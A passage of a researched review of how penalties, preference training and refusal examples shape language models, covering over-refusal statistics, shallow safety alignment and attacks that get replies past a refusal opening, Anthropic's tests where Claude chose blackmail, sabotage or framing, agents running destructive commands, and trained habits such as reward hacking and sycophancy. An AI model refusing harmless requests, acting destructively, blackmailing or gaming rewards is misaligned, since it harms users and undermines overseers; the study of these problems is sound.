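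The score predicted displacement well. The researchers sorted a standard preference dataset by CHES, took groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking, and trained a separate model on each group. Preferred answers lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained probability in the lowest-scoring groups. Two simpler measures, including the number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other, failed to predict this, so pairs with similar wording aren't necessarily the ones that cause displacement. A long rejected answer paired with a short preferred one tends to have a high score, because nearly all the hidden vectors point in broadly similar directions.

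In the most worrying result, two models refused fewer unsafe requests after training meant to make them refuse more. Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B, both already trained to refuse many such requests, each wrote two replies to every request. A refusal counted as better than a reply that complied, and a reward model broke ties. After DPO on these pairs, the refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama.

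For more than 70% of the requests, both replies were refusals. In those pairs, the loss penalized an acceptable refusal for being slightly worse than another, much as it had penalized "Never" in favour of "No". Training separately on pairs in which both replies complied also lowered the refusal rate.

Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the drop and raised the refusal rate. Adding an imitation loss on the preferred replies also prevented the drop but raised the refusal rate less. The models also did well when trained on pairs of replies that other models had written and people had labeled, and the preferred replies became more likely.

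Displacement also helps reconcile these results with the value of near misses. In the multiple-choice experiment, the second copy could learn wrong answers without lowering the first copy's probability for the right ones. In preference training, the same weights are trained on both answers, so a useful near miss should resemble the right answer but differ clearly on the point that matters. CHES scores would show whether the plausible wrong solutions meet this condition, but nobody has measured them.

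### What later work changed

Some later methods change the loss instead of the data. DPO-Shift, a 2025 variant of DPO, shrinks the rejected answer's part of the loss. This keeps the preferred answer more probable but narrows the gap between the two answers' probabilities, so the developer has to balance these two effects.

Other work questions how far the analysis of a single step can explain a whole training run. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025, revised 2026), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, measured the effect of the penalty separately throughout training. (They are neither the team that studied toxic pretraining text nor the one that studied invalid reasoning in prompts.) They collected the fully trained model's answers to new prompts, then went back to earlier checkpoints. At each one they calculated

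$$\delta = \nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{end}} \cdot \nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{penalty}}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{end}}$ is the imitation loss on those final answers and $\nabla$ gives the slope of a loss with respect to every weight. A positive $\delta$ means that the penalty was already moving the model towards its eventual answers.

When models were trained on penalties alone, $\delta$ was positive throughout, so the penalty steered them towards particular alternatives. With DPO, by contrast, the reward for preferred answers mostly steered the model on prompts like those in training, and the penalty pushed in no clear direction. On prompts from another dataset, the DPO penalty first pushed the model away from its final answers and later towards them.

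Wang and colleagues suggest that the penalty first restrains the model and later helps it generalize to new kinds of prompts. Their measure doesn't assess the quality of the final answers, and the DPO models had fewer than 3 billion parameters. But the results are a reason not to assume that the squeezing effect, which describes a single training step, keeps pushing the model in the same direction over many steps.

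### Reinforcement learning from penalties alone

Reinforcement learning penalizes the model's own failed attempts, and Zhu and colleagues tested how much a model could learn from those alone. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 mathematics problems, with eight attempts at each. One version learned only from its right attempts and another only from its wrong ones. They compared both with GRPO, a common algorithm that uses all the attempts.

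The table gives the percentage of problems that each version solved in one attempt and in at least one of 256 attempts.

| Training | MATH, 1 | MATH, 256 | AIME 2025, 1 | AIME 2025, 256 | AMC23, 1 | AMC23, 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 | 41.0 | 100.0 |
| Rewards only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 | 62.6 | 92.5 |
| Penalties only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 100.0 |
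| Both (GRPO) | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 | 61.7 | 97.5 |
| Both, rewards cut to a tenth | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 | 62.0 | 97.5 |

With one attempt per problem, the model trained only on penalties did almost as well as the one trained with GRPO. With 256 attempts, it did at least as well as the untrained model, while the model trained only on rewards did worse than the untrained model. That drop was 5.7 points on MATH, which is more reliable than the results on AIME, where there are only 30 problems and the untrained, penalties-only and rewards-only models differ from one another by one to three problems.

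Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the redistribution described earlier, in which a penalty shifts probability to other answers that were already fairly likely, while a reward concentrates it on the solutions the model happened to find. Entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many options, stayed close to its original level under penalties and fell quickly under rewards, which is consistent with this account. The penalty also has little effect on words that the model gives a probability close to 1, which protects grammar and common phrases in wrong solutions.

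Reward-only and penalty-only training are more alike than these results suggest. Let $P$ be the probability that the model solves a problem. The reward-only loss is $-P$, and the penalty-only loss is the probability of failing, $1 - P$. These differ by a constant, so they have the same slope. With unlimited attempts at each problem, both would change the weights in the same way.

The difference must therefore come from having only eight attempts and from details of the training software. If all eight are right, reward-only training still makes those solutions more likely and other right solutions less likely, while penalty-only training doesn't change the model. If all eight are wrong, only penalty-only training changes the model. This supports the view that penalties preserve variety because they stop once a problem is solved, but it doesn't mean that a wrong attempt contains more information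 than a right one.

Penalties seem to work by bringing out abilities the model already has. Qwen3-4B has a thinking mode, in which it reasons at length before it answers. With thinking off, penalty-only training raised its score on MATH to 94.0%, close to the 94.5% it gets with thinking on. Reward-only training did not improve its score. All these experiments used Qwen models, which are unusually strong at mathematics for their size, and a model with weaker existing abilities might gain less.

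With penalty-only training, performance also declined noticeably after hundreds of updates. The version that kept rewards at a tenth of their usual strength didn't have this problem, and it had the best score in two of the six columns above.

Penalties seem to play a different role in ordinary reinforcement learning, where they act together with rewards. Wang and colleagues found that under GRPO and a similar algorithm, PPO, the penalties mostly pushed against the rewards rather than steadily steering the model towards its final answers. This opposition may keep the model trying alternatives. The redistribution that happens under penalties alone may therefore not show what penalties do when combined with rewards.

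### Penalties on an agent's actions

An agent can reach the right result in a bad way, for instance by deleting files it should have kept. A reward for the result alone won't discourage this. In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) used a fixed rule to detect each forbidden action and penalized only the tokens of that action. They kept the reward for completing the task and added a smaller credit for actions that follow the rules.

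Researchers trained Qwen3-4B on TerminalBench, a set of tasks in which an agent types commands into a real computer system. When rewarded only for the outcome, the agent took 3.71 harmful actions per task. With the penalty, it took 0.66. Its productive actions rose from 4 to about 13 per task, so it hadn't become safer by doing less. But it completed only about 10% of the tasks, compared with 12% for the agent without the penalty, and a more capable agent might not show the same reduction in harmful actions. On simpler, simulated tasks, agents trained with the full method solved most problems and broke almost no rules.

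The penalty also helps when every attempt fails. GRPO trains a model on the differences in score between several attempts at the same task. If all of them fail, the scores are equal and the model learns nothing. A penalty can still give an attempt that ran a destructive command a lower score than one that didn't. In a software repair experiment, an 8-billion-parameter agent solved almost nothing with or without the penalty, but the agent trained with it largely stopped repeating failed commands and editing code without testing it.

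When Li and Shi removed the outcome reward and kept only the penalty, the agent's success rate fell to zero in every run. It had learned to avoid forbidden actions by not acting, which carried no penalty. Penalties alone worked well in the mathematics experiments because a model that leaves a problem unanswered gets the same penalty as one that answers wrongly, so it can avoid the penalty only by answering correctly.

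Penalties couldn't teach an action the agent never tried. In one simulated task, the agent had to read an access-control file before writing to a protected one. It never did so on its own, and every method based only on rewards and penalties failed. Adding one demonstration of the right procedure solved the problem.

### Penalties without an answer key

Both kinds of reinforcement learning above need something to check answers or actions. Pei, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Negative Self-Distillation*, look for mistakes without such a check. A model first solves a problem, then writes an instruction that would encourage bad reasoning on it, such as to reason carelessly. Two frozen copies of the original model process the solution, one with this instruction and one without. If the instruction makes a token in the solution more likely, the training penalizes that token. The training does not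 pair the solution with a correct answer, and the solution may well be correct itself.

For a token with probability $p$ in the model being trained, the penalty is

$$\frac{G}{2 - p}, \qquad G = \max(0,\; p_{\text{careless}} - p_{\text{normal}})$$

where $p_{\text{careless}}$ and $p_{\text{normal}}$ are the frozen copies' probabilities. The slope with respect to the token's logit is $G\,p(1-p)/(2-p)^2$, which is largest when $p$ is two-thirds and small for tokens that are almost certain or very rare. At $p = 0.99$ it is about $0.01\,G$. The ordinary unlikelihood loss would give $0.99\,G$, enough to damage the model's use of commas and spaces if $G$ were large.

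The method raised average scores on seven mathematics tests by 2.3 points for Qwen3-1.7B, 7.5 for Qwen3-4B and 6.0 for Qwen3-8B, all with thinking mode off. It did better than training the models to imitate copies of themselves that could see the right solutions. The 4B model also used words such as "wait" about twice as often, a sign that it was checking its work more.

It is doubtful that the models were learning to avoid carelessness, because the 4B model improved by a similar amount when Pei and colleagues replaced the careless instruction with irrelevant Wikipedia articles. The penalty may instead fall on any token that becomes more likely when something disturbs the context. Training also needed a second loss term to keep the model close to its original probabilities, and it collapsed after about 120 updates without that term.

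### Why the source of the wrong answer matters

The earlier worked example helps explain why penalties tend to be safer on a model's own answers than on stored ones. The model answers "Melbourne" with probability 0.75, "Canberra" with 0.15 and "Sydney" with 0.05. Training on a stored example that penalizes the log-probability of "Sydney" strongly pushes down an answer the model seldom gives. One step lowers the probability of "Canberra" to 0.095 and makes "Melbourne", the model's main mistake, more likely.

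If the model samples its own answers and every wrong one receives the same penalty, "Melbourne" is penalized most often because the model gives it most often. Averaged over many samples, one step raises the probability of "Canberra" to 0.181 and lowers that of "Melbourne" to 0.713. Rewarding "Canberra" would produce the same average step, because lowering the total probability of wrong answers raises the probability of the right one. Penalizing only the wrong answer in the stored example doesn't guarantee this, because other wrong answers can become more likely instead.

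With fresh sampling, the penalty also fades as a mistake becomes rare and ends when the model stops making it. In DPO, a stored pair continues to penalize the wrong answer for as long as it remains in the dataset, because the pair's weight shrinks only slowly.

The refusal experiment seems to show the opposite, because DPO did damage when it used the models' own replies and none when it used pairs from other models. But the models wrote those replies once, before training began, so the replies became less typical of the models as training went on. More importantly, most of the rejected replies weren't wrong. Penalizing a model's own answer is safe only if the answer is wrong and differs enough from the one the developer wants. Deng and colleagues found a similar problem in reinforcement learning, where penalizing sound steps in wrong solutions made correct solutions less likely.

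None of these experiments changes only the source of the wrong answers. The preference studies and the reinforcement learning studies also differ in their losses, their tasks and whether the answers were checked. A fair test would train the same model with the same loss on equally plausible mistakes, some its own and some from another model.

Training on a model's own answers also has a drawback, because it rarely penalizes answers the model rarely gives. In the example, the average step raises the probability of "Sydney" slightly, to 0.053. This hardly matters for a geography question, but if the rare answer is instructions for making a weapon, a developer can't wait for the model to produce it by chance, and has to write prompts that draw it out or supply examples from elsewhere.

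## Safety experiments: what refusal examples teach

A developer who wants to prevent a rare harmful answer doesn't have to write it out. An ordinary refusal example shows the model the harmful request and trains it only on a reply that declines. This avoids rewarding harmful words, which happens when a model is trained on harmful text that carries a warning. It also avoids penalizing acceptable refusals, which happened in the preference training that made two models refuse less.

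A refusal example gives the model little chance to learn harmful behavior, but the model can still learn the wrong rule for when to decline. A thousand refused requests about weapons and burglary fit the rule "decline if the answer would help someone do harm", but they may fit "decline if the request contains a word like 'kill'" nearly as well.

### A few hundred refusals

In 2023, many freely available chat models had no deliberate safety training. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) found that a LLaMA model fine-tuned only on general instructions gave unsafe replies to 44 of 50 malicious instructions. They then trained three models, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, on 20,000 general examples mixed with 100 to 2,000 safety examples. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the safe replies, most of which were refusals. Adding 500 to 1,000 safety examples, at most 5% of the data, made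 the models much less harmful without lowering their scores on general tests.

But the models did not learn exactly the intended rule. After training on 2,000 safety examples, the smaller LLaMA model was overly cautious on more than half of 50 harmless test questions, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?" Models trained to refuse harmful questions ("How do I break into a house?") also complied with harmful instructions ("Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house") more often than models trained to refuse instructions.

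### How refusals spread to harmless requests

Over-refusal means declining harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, reproduced it in newer models by training them on 20,000 general examples and 1,000 refusals. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3 8B then responded safely to more than 90% of harmful requests, but refused more than 20% of harmless look-alikes, such as a question about how to "kill" a Python process. The rate depends heavily on the test. Qwen2.5-7B refused 13% of look-alikes on two benchmarks and 66% on OR-Bench.

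The two kinds of refusal rose together during training. For part of the run, a smaller Qwen model had about a 10% probability of refusing even a request to describe how hurricanes form.

Lu and colleagues explain this with Ren and Sutherland's analysis of how a training step on one prompt changes predictions on another. For a harmful training request $x$ and some other request $x'$, the link between them is

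$$K(x', x) = \nabla_\theta z(x')\,\nabla_\theta z(x)^\top$$

where $z(x)$ is the list of logits for the first token of the reply, and $\nabla_\theta$ gives the slope of each logit with respect to every weight. If the same weights control the first token in both cases, $K$ is large, and making a refusal of $x$ more likely also changes the reply to $x'$. The analysis covers only the first token because it largely decides whether the reply will be a refusal.

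In a sample of 25 harmful requests and 25 harmless look-alikes, the two kinds were strongly linked, and refusal training barely changed that link. Nothing therefore pushed the model to start treating them differently as training went on.

The size of $K$ doesn't show whether a look-alike moves towards a refusal or towards a helpful reply. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, measured the direction. Let $m$ be the log-probability of refusing a look-alike minus the log-probability of answering it. A small training step on harmful requests changes it by

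$$\Delta m \approx \eta\,(g_{\text{refuse}} - g_{\text{answer}}) \cdot g_{\text{harmful}}$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, and the vectors are the directions in weight space that most quickly raise the probability of refusing the look-alike, answering it, and refusing the harmful requests. In Llama 2 7B Chat, the direction for refusing harmful requests overlapped more with refusing the look-alike than with answering it, so $m$ tends to rise. Refusals also tend to repeat the same wording, so the steps from many harmful examples point the same way and add up, while steps from helpful replies are more scattered.

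Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested the learned rule more directly in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*. They had GPT-4o remove the harm from the training requests while changing as little else as possible. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet and stealing documents became one about opening the cabinet and retrieving them "legally and securely". Before refusal training, a Llama 3 model without safety training refused 4% of these edited requests. It refused all of them after training on refusals alone, and 71% after training on a mixture of refusals and helpful replies. After the mixed training, it refused 45% of loose paraphrases that dropped many of the original details.

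Those rates partly reflect unusually harsh training. When Xue and colleagues combined the refusals with about 22,000 ordinary instructions, the same model refused 96% of grade-school mathematics problems, which don't resemble harmful requests. Bianchi and colleagues saw no comparable effect.

### Teaching the difference

Lu and colleagues' remedy is to add a stage, which they call contrastive refinement, before the usual refusal training. Unlike contrastive training on preference pairs, which compares answers, this stage compares requests. The model reads 500 harmful requests and 250 harmless ones that resemble them, and a loss makes its activations in a middle layer more similar for requests of the same kind and less similar for requests of different kinds.

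The obvious alternative is to add look-alikes with helpful replies to the fine-tuning data. The table compares the two approaches, with the percentages for four of the benchmarks averaged.

| Model | Training | Look-alikes refused, XSTest | Look-alikes refused, four other tests | Safe replies to harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Refusals | 34 | 28.0 | 95 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Refusals and answered look-alikes | 26 | 22.5 | 95 |
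| Qwen2.5-7B | Contrastive stage, then refusals | 7 | 12.0 | 94 |
| Llama 3 8B | Refusals | 21 | 18.3 | 93 |
| Llama 3 8B | Refusals and answered look-alikes | 16 | 18.3 | 91 |
| Llama 3 8B | Contrastive stage, then refusals | 7 | 8.5 | 91 |

The look-alikes used in training came from XSTest, so the other four tests are a better guide. On those, the contrastive stage cut refusals by more than half and barely affected safety. But Llama 3 8B's score on a science knowledge test dropped from 45% to 39%, and an AI judge preferred the two models' replies to those of the ordinarily trained versions in only 46% of comparisons. The stage also reduced the link $K$ between harmful requests and look-alikes, but that measurement also used look-alikes from XSTest.

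The remedy worked less well when Chen and colleagues tried it on two Llama 2 chat models and one Gemma model. In 8 of 15 comparisons, the models answered fewer look-alikes with the remedy than with plain fine-tuning. The baseline may explain much of the difference, because answered look-alikes made up a fifth of Chen and colleagues' 500 training examples but only about 1% of the data in the earlier study. Plain fine-tuning on those 500 examples raised the share of hard OR-Bench requests that Llama 2 7B Chat answered from 26% to 66%, while its two safety scores changed by no more than two points. Chen and colleagues' own method raised that share to 77%. It removes the part of each look-alike's update that lies along the main directions of the harmful examples, and adds a contrastive loss.

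The choice of harmless examples can matter more than their number. Xue and colleagues replaced the 22,000 ordinary instructions with 248 harmless ones based on their edited requests, each with a helpful reply. Refusals of mathematics problems fell from 96% to 1%, and refusals in a set of everyday requests fell from 57% to 21%. The model also complied with harmful requests more often, at a rate of 8% instead of 1% on one test.

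More refusals don't necessarily make a model safer. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models, which refused between 0.26% and 40.7% of the harmless requests in OR-Bench. These rates had almost no correlation (−0.03) with how often the models complied with harmful requests. Airavata 7B refused harmless requests most often but still complied with 11.7% of harmful ones, whereas Qwen2.5 7B refused 0.8% of harmless requests and complied with 0.16% of harmful ones. The models differ in too many other ways for this comparison to isolate the effect of adding refusals, and refusals of harmful and harmless requests can still rise together within a single training run.

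### Refusal phrases and reasons

A typical refusal has two parts, a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" and an explanation. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) separated them by training models on 1,024 general examples and 256 safety examples, changing only the replies to the harmful requests. The replies contained the phrase, the explanation, or both. The table shows the percentage of requests that two of the models answered. The harmful requests come from two tests, and the last column for each model pools two sets of harmless look-alikes.

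| Replies in training | Llama 3.1 8B: harmful | Llama 3.1 8B: look-alikes | Mistral 7B: harmful | Mistral 7B: look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase only | 3 and 2 | 46 | 5 and 1 | 55 |
| Phrase, then reasons | 2 and 2 | 40 | 1 and 0 | 52 |
| Reasons only | 2 and 6 | 65 | 4 and 6 | 76 |
| Reasons that name the requested act | 4 and 5 | 75 | 6 and 8 | 84 |
| Reasons that avoid naming it | 3 and 2 | 63 | 4 and 3 | 75 |

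Dropping the refusal phrase from the training examples let the models answer many more harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. In most of these comparisons, it also made them slightly more willing to answer harmful requests. However, on four tests with deliberately misleading requests, models trained on reasons alone did about as well as those trained on both the phrase and the reasons.

Reasons that name the act ("Counterfeiting money is illegal") helped more than vague ones ("Engaging in this kind of behavior is illegal"). Here the model is trained to produce words for the harmful act, since they are in the reply. With the specific reasons, compliance with harmful requests was one to five points higher than with the vague ones, a small increase compared with the gain on harmless requests.

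Using a fixed opening seems to cause more of the problem than the word "sorry" does. When Kim and Kim replaced the refusal before the reasons with "Thank you for asking!", Llama answered only 45% of look-alikes, compared with 65% for reasons alone. Using 15 different refusal phrases instead of one raised the figure from 40% to 55%, and moving the phrase to the end of the reply raised it to 56%. With a fixed opening, the model seems to learn a simple rule about which words in a request call for that opening.

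To test this link, the researchers added the refusal phrase only to replies whose requests contained a chosen word. When the word was "shoot", the model answered 72% of harmless requests containing it, compared with 88% after training on reasons alone. The result for "money" is less clear, because compliance fell from 60% to 36% when the phrase was paired with "money", but also fell to 42% when it was paired with any of the other words.

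Kim and Kim found much the same difference without training. They gave untuned models a prompt with five worked examples, two of which declined harmful requests. When those two gave reasons without a refusal phrase, Llama answered 83% of look-alikes, compared with 59% when they included both reasons and the phrase. The model can therefore pick up the association from its context as well as from training.

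### Why refusal training stays shallow

The opening of a refusal largely determines the rest. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 2 7B Chat 330 harmful requests, and it began 96% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The version of the model from before safety training gave harmful replies to 69% of the requests. When the researchers started each of its replies with a refusal phrase, that rate fell to between 2% and 16%, depending on the phrase. This version could already continue a refusal, so safety training only had to make the model start one.

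They call the result shallow alignment. When they compared the trained and untrained models' predictions along harmful answers, the two differed a lot at the first few tokens and much less after that. The probability of a complete harmful answer $h$ to a request $x$ is a product:

$$P(h \mid x) = P(h_1 \mid x) \times P(h_2, h_3, \ldots \mid x, h_1)$$

Training can bring this close to zero by shrinking only the first factor, the probability of the opening token $h_1$. The second factor can stay high, so the model is still vulnerable whenever something gets the reply past its usual opening.

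*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) explains why a model learns so little from the later tokens of a refusal. As in the worked example with "Sydney", imitating a token with probability $p$ pushes its logit up by $1 - p$. If the model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.01, the push is 0.99. Once the reply reads "I cannot fulfill your", the word "request" might have a probability of 0.95, and the push is only 0.05. The paper proves that the training signal is small at late positions if the original model is nearly certain of the tokens there. Its measurements on two Llama models support a weaker version of this claim. The average probability of the next token in a refusal rose sharply after the opening but levelled off at around 0.5, so later tokens still provide some signal.

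Reinforcement learning doesn't automatically fix this. Qi and colleagues point out that if a model always opens with a refusal, it almost never writes the later parts of a harmful answer, so there is little to penalize.

Their remedy is a recovery example, in which the reply begins with part of a harmful answer, breaks off and refuses. The loss is

$$-\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\leq k})$$

where $r$ is the refusal and $h_{\leq k}$ is the first $k$ tokens of the harmful answer. The harmful opening is to the right of the bar, as context, so it is in the training data but not in the loss, as with loss masking. About half the time $k$ is zero, which gives an ordinary refusal example, and otherwise it is a random number up to 100.

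Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on 256 of these examples, along with harmless instructions paired with the model's own earlier replies to keep its other behaviour the same. In eight tests of ways around the model's refusals, the attacks' success rates fell from 37–84% to 1–19%. The model's win rate against an older OpenAI model on ordinary replies fell only slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%. This comparison with the original model doesn't separate the effect of the harmful openings from that of training on more refusals.

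Recovery training can also spread refusals to harmless requests. Xue and colleagues trained Llama 2 on a version in which the reply opens with a brief agreement to help. When the harmless training data were ordinary instructions, the share of mathematics problems the model refused rose from under 1% to 51%, but with their matched examples it was 1%. Their formula for the loss includes the opening, which would reward the model for starting to comply. They credit the method to Qi and colleagues, whose formula leaves the opening out, so it is unclear which loss Xue and colleagues used.

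### Reasons that carry over to new situations

An AI agent may also have a chance to do harm that nobody requested. In the Anthropic report *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied fictional dilemmas in which Claude Sonnet 4 could pursue its goal through blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. The model took the harmful option in 22% of cases on average.

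The researchers first trained Claude on about 10,000 similar dilemmas, using only replies that had not taken the harmful option. As in a refusal example, the prompt offered the wrong action and the loss rewarded a good reply. This only reduced the rate to 15%. They then used extra instructions to get replies in which Claude discussed its values, and removed the instructions before training. That reduced the rate to about 3%, or about 1% with nearly three times as much data. But neither amount of data reduced misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which cover a much wider range of situations.

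Training on a quite different dataset did generalize. In these conversations, a user faced the ethical dilemma and Claude gave advice in line with its constitution, Anthropic's account of how Claude should behave. Training on three million tokens of this advice worked as well on the original dilemmas as training on 85 million tokens of similar dilemmas, and the resulting model also did better on an older version of the audits.

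The change of subject can't be the whole explanation. The last step in preparing the advice was to have Claude rewrite every reply to fit the constitution more closely. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped this step, the model still took the harmful option in 19% of cases, hardly better than with no training. The researchers think the advice works because it teaches ethical reasoning along with the right answers. Training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs also helped. In one experiment, it cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the training material contained no such dilemma.

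They also found that training on these good replies reduced misbehaviour more when the training prompt told Claude to stop at nothing to achieve its goals. This fits the equation for inoculation prompting, although that method uses bad replies, because the prompt widened the gap between what the model would have done and what the reply showed.

According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the blackmail test, whereas Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in up to 96% of cases. The score is weak evidence for Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, because Anthropic trained both on dilemmas like those in the test. In situations far from its training, Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such dilemmas.

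## Deployed systems and developers' advice

Companies that run commercial chatbots see far more unwanted output than researchers do, but they rarely publish controlled comparisons. OpenAI documented in detail one case in which its models mentioned goblins too often. The company traced the problem to the models' training, then tried both changing the training and using a prompt to forbid the words.

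### How ChatGPT came to mention goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, and use of "gremlin" rose by 52%. The words appeared in metaphors, and a single use was harmless. They became even more common with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI found that most of the uses came from a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. This personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". Nerdy responses therefore averaged about 78 times as many mentions of "goblin" as other responses.

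In the Nerdy system prompt, OpenAI asked for a playful, enthusiastic mentor, and the parts it quotes don't mention creatures. The goblins came from reinforcement learning, in which OpenAI used a reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style. When OpenAI compared the scores this reward gave to answers to the same problems, answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" tended to score higher than those without in 76.2% of the datasets it audited. If these words had no effect on the score, that would happen in about half of the datasets. OpenAI doesn't report how large the differences in score were.

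The reward applied only to Nerdy responses, but the habit spread beyond them. During training, creature words increased by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI then reused some of the model's outputs as data for supervised fine-tuning. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples with goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become verbal tics, although most uses of "frog" were legitimate. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did.

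So the training data contained the unwanted words without marking them as unwanted, and training reinforced them twice, first through the Nerdy reward and then through imitation. The evidence for the first step is strong, because OpenAI compared scores on the same problems, but the evidence for the second is weaker. OpenAI doesn't report training a copy of GPT-5.5 without the reused text, so it is unclear how much of the habit came from that text.

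### How far a trained habit spreads

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, studied this kind of spread in two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B. (They are not the Zhao and colleagues who classed training methods as on-policy or off-policy.) They trained the models to imitate answers that always included the word "goblin", using one of 15 system prompts each time. They did the same for sycophancy, reward hacking and unusually short reasoning, which made 120 trained models in all. For each one they calculated

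$$\Delta = B_{\text{training prompt}} - \overline{B}_{\text{other prompts}}$$

where $B$ is how strongly the model shows the habit under a given prompt and the bar denotes an average. A model that says "goblin" in 90% of its answers under the training prompt and 30% under the others has a $\Delta$ of 60 points. A high $\Delta$ means that the habit has stayed where the model learned it.

Habits spread further when the training prompt produced activations similar to those produced with no system prompt. The correlation between $\Delta$ and the distance from those default activations was 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama. Zhao and colleagues infer that a model has a default persona that influences all its others, so a habit that changes the default shows up in the others too.

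They tested this by first training a model to answer under a "Playful" prompt as it would with no system prompt. Habits that the model then learned under the Playful prompt spread further, with $\Delta$ falling from 26.0 to 5.6 for sycophancy and from 18.5 to −0.1 for reward hacking, but only from 61.9 to 51.3 for goblins. The goblin habit remained mostly confined to the Playful prompt in this small model, whereas in ChatGPT it spread beyond a similar personality. OpenAI's reuse of outputs as training data might explain the difference, but so might its use of reinforcement learning or the size of its models.

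### Retraining and banning

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026. For future training, it removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered out data containing creature words. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the company added an instruction to the prompt of Codex, its coding agent. The instruction forbids mentioning goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, according to Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’*.

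The filter removes the words from the training data. The ban puts them in the prompt and leaves the habit in the weights. Filtering helps only future models, and a crude filter would also discard legitimate mentions of frogs. A ban works immediately, if it works at all, and is easy to reverse. OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the lines about goblins.

OpenAI published no measurements of how well the ban or the filter worked. Goblins became rarer in GPT-5.4 Thinking in mid-March, but OpenAI attributes that to retiring the Nerdy personality. Without a comparison, we can't tell whether a goblin that appears despite the ban is one the ban failed to prevent or one it caused. The case shows how training produces a habit, but it doesn't settle whether bans backfire. Running the same Codex tasks with and without the ban would help, and the published command makes this easy.

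In one of their smaller experiments, Zhao and colleagues measured how well an instruction can suppress a trained behaviour. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B to accept harmful requests, and it then accepted all of them when it had no system prompt. A system prompt telling it to refuse such requests reduced this to 26.2%, while the original model accepted none. This incomplete suppression matches what researchers found when they measured bans on single words.

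### A banned style in a working chatbot

Ikeda and Ishikawa (2026), in *Where the Evidence Lives*, report figures for a ban in a deployed system. They ran Lita, a companion chatbot, on an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model for about a month with nine colleagues. Lita's prompt prohibited poetic language and named nine forbidden expressions. The ban applied to everything Lita wrote to users, but not to the private notes in which it recorded what it had "noticed" about itself. The researchers also counted words about sound and other senses, which the prompt didn't name.

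| Text | Ban in the prompt | Named expressions, per message or note | Sensory words, per message or note | Sensory words per 1,000 characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lita's replies | Yes | 1.1% | 15.6% | 5.35 |
| Messages Lita started | Yes | 0.9% | 21.7% | 5.46 |
| Lita's private notes | No | 17.4% | 47.3% | 10.62 |
| Users' messages | Not applicable | 0.0% | 4.3% | 2.50 |

The named expressions were rare where the ban applied, so the ban clearly didn't cause the model to use them often. It is harder to tell how much the ban helped, because reflective notes are likely to be more poetic than chat anyway. A fair test would have compared the same conversations with and without the ban.

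Lita still used sensory words about twice as often as the users did, after adjusting for length, and one user complained of its "strong fixation on sound". The prompt also forbade ellipses, yet 13.0% of Lita's replies contained one. Ikeda and Ishikawa don't say how common ellipses were without the ban, so we can't tell whether it backfired.

The prompt at first told Lita only, and vaguely, not to become "poem-like". The developers kept seeing poetic output, so they added the list of expressions. The list suppressed the words it named better than it suppressed the poetic style.

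### Anthropic's advice

Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* (November 2026 version) includes the formatting tip "Tell Claude what to do instead of what not to do". To avoid markdown, a simple notation for headings, bold text and lists, it suggests replacing "Do not use markdown in your response" with a request for flowing paragraphs of prose. The request may work better because it describes the desired result, while the ban only rules out one format. But the request also leaves out the word "markdown", so comparing the two prompts couldn't show how much of any improvement came from clearer instructions and how much from avoiding priming.

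Anthropic's own sample prompts contain many bans. A longer prompt on formatting, just below that tip, asks for prose but also forbids most lists, with the ban in capital letters. Another tells Claude to answer directly and not to start with phrases like "Here is..." or "Based on...". Anthropic adds that developers can use software to remove any that still appear. A third, on web design, lists overused fonts to avoid. All three prompts also describe what Claude should do.

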